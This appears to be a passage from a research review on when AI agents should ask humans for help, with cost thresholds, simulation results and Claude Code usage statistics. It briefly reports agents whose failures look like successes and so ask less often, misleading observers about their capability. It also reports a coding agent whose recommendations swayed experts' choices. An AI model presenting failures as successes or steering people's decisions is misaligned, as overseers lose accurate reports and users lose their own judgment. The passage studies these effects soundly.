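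Another policy is to ask when the evidence is unclear. Pathak and Krishna trained a separate classifier on the images and used its certainty to measure how much each one revealed about the cause. This is a good guide for a robot that interprets images as well as the classifier does. When the robot arm failed to find an object, the classifier identified the cause 91% of the time, but Cosmos-Reason2 managed only 31%. A rule based on the evidence would tell Cosmos-Reason2 to act, for an expected cost of 7.9, when asking would cost only 5.5. (Pathak and Krishna applied their evidence rule only to dropped objects.)

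The robot can sometimes get better evidence without asking a person. The classifier was 99% accurate at identifying why an object had slipped when it used the forces in the robot's wrist and gripper, but only about 55% accurate when it used images. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 31% to 51% when it received the force readings as text alongside the images. If reading the sensors costs 0.5, the expected cost of that option is about 6.4. Asking a person has a lower expected cost, 5.5, if a question costs 3, but a higher one, 8.5, if a question costs 6.

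### Confident mistakes

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses how much an agent loses by misjudging its own chance of success. Here the helper is a stronger AI model, and the agent can hand over the task partway through. If the helper succeeds with probability q, handing over costs γ and a wrong answer costs L, then an agent that has finished its work should hand over when its chance of being right is below

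q − γ/L.

With Shaikh's values of 0.9 for q, 0.15 for γ and 1 for L, the threshold is 0.75. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right but estimates it at 80%. It keeps its answer, for an expected loss of 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 it would expect to lose by handing over. Shaikh proves that at this threshold the average extra loss from such mistakes is at most L times the average error in the estimate. In this example, that limit is 0.20. An error adds no loss if the estimate and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold, because the agent makes the same choice.

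In a simulation, Shaikh found that making 30% of the agent's failures look like successes lowered final accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked for help less often, in 37% of cases instead of 47%, so someone watching only the rate of requests might have thought it was becoming more capable. A better threshold for asking can't fix this, because the agent can't tell these failures from real successes.

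The simulated helper succeeds 90% of the time no matter how hard the task is, which makes asking look more useful than it is. A stronger model can also correct a factual mistake without information about what the user wants. In the warehouse, it might confirm that the bracket is bad, but it couldn't determine whether the operator minds.

### Stops and interruptions in ordinary use

Anthropic studied 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that as tasks become more complex, Claude Code asks for clarification more often and people interrupt it more often, but its requests increase faster. On complex tasks, it asks more often than people interrupt it.

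New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step beforehand, which leaves them little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

In 32% of interruptions, users supply missing technical context or corrections. These interruptions are the most likely to mean that the agent should have asked a question. If the share is the same for new and experienced users, they occur in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. But the agent could not have foreseen some of them, and users will have missed other mistakes.

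Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both changes could have happened because the models became more capable, even if they got no better at choosing when to ask. The figures also cover only one company's product, rely on that company's own model to classify the sessions, and predate the current models.

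### What changes when real people answer

In HiL-Bench, a relevant question always gets a correct answer, and in the timing study the experiment simply gives the agent the right information. The simulated customers, the person helping the robot arm, and the "human" in Overman and Bayati's tool-use experiment are also scripts or language models. None of these tests has several agents waiting for the same person.

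Zhou also recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator, and they were less helpful than a simulated operator. In 43% of their replies to an agent's incorrect plan, the people left out the fact that would have corrected it. The simulated operator, which Zhou had not adjusted to match them, left it out in 7%.

As an illustration, we can put both rates into Pathak and Krishna's formula, treating each omission as an unhelpful answer and every other reply as correct. A robot should then ask the simulated operator whenever its own accuracy is below 68%, but ask the real people only when it is below 47%. At an accuracy of 40%, the gain from asking is about 2.6 with the simulated operator and about 0.4 with the real people. An agent that learned when to ask from a cooperative simulator would therefore ask real people too often.

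The benefit of asking can also depend on how the person words the answer. Pathak and Krishna's simulated person normally named the cause in the same terms as the robot's list of options. When the person instead described what had happened, such as the object sliding out of the fingers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. Two of the four models they tested this way were barely affected.

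The person's answer may also depend on which option the agent favours. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that favoured a randomly chosen option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. An agent that recommends an answer when it asks may therefore learn little about what the person wanted.
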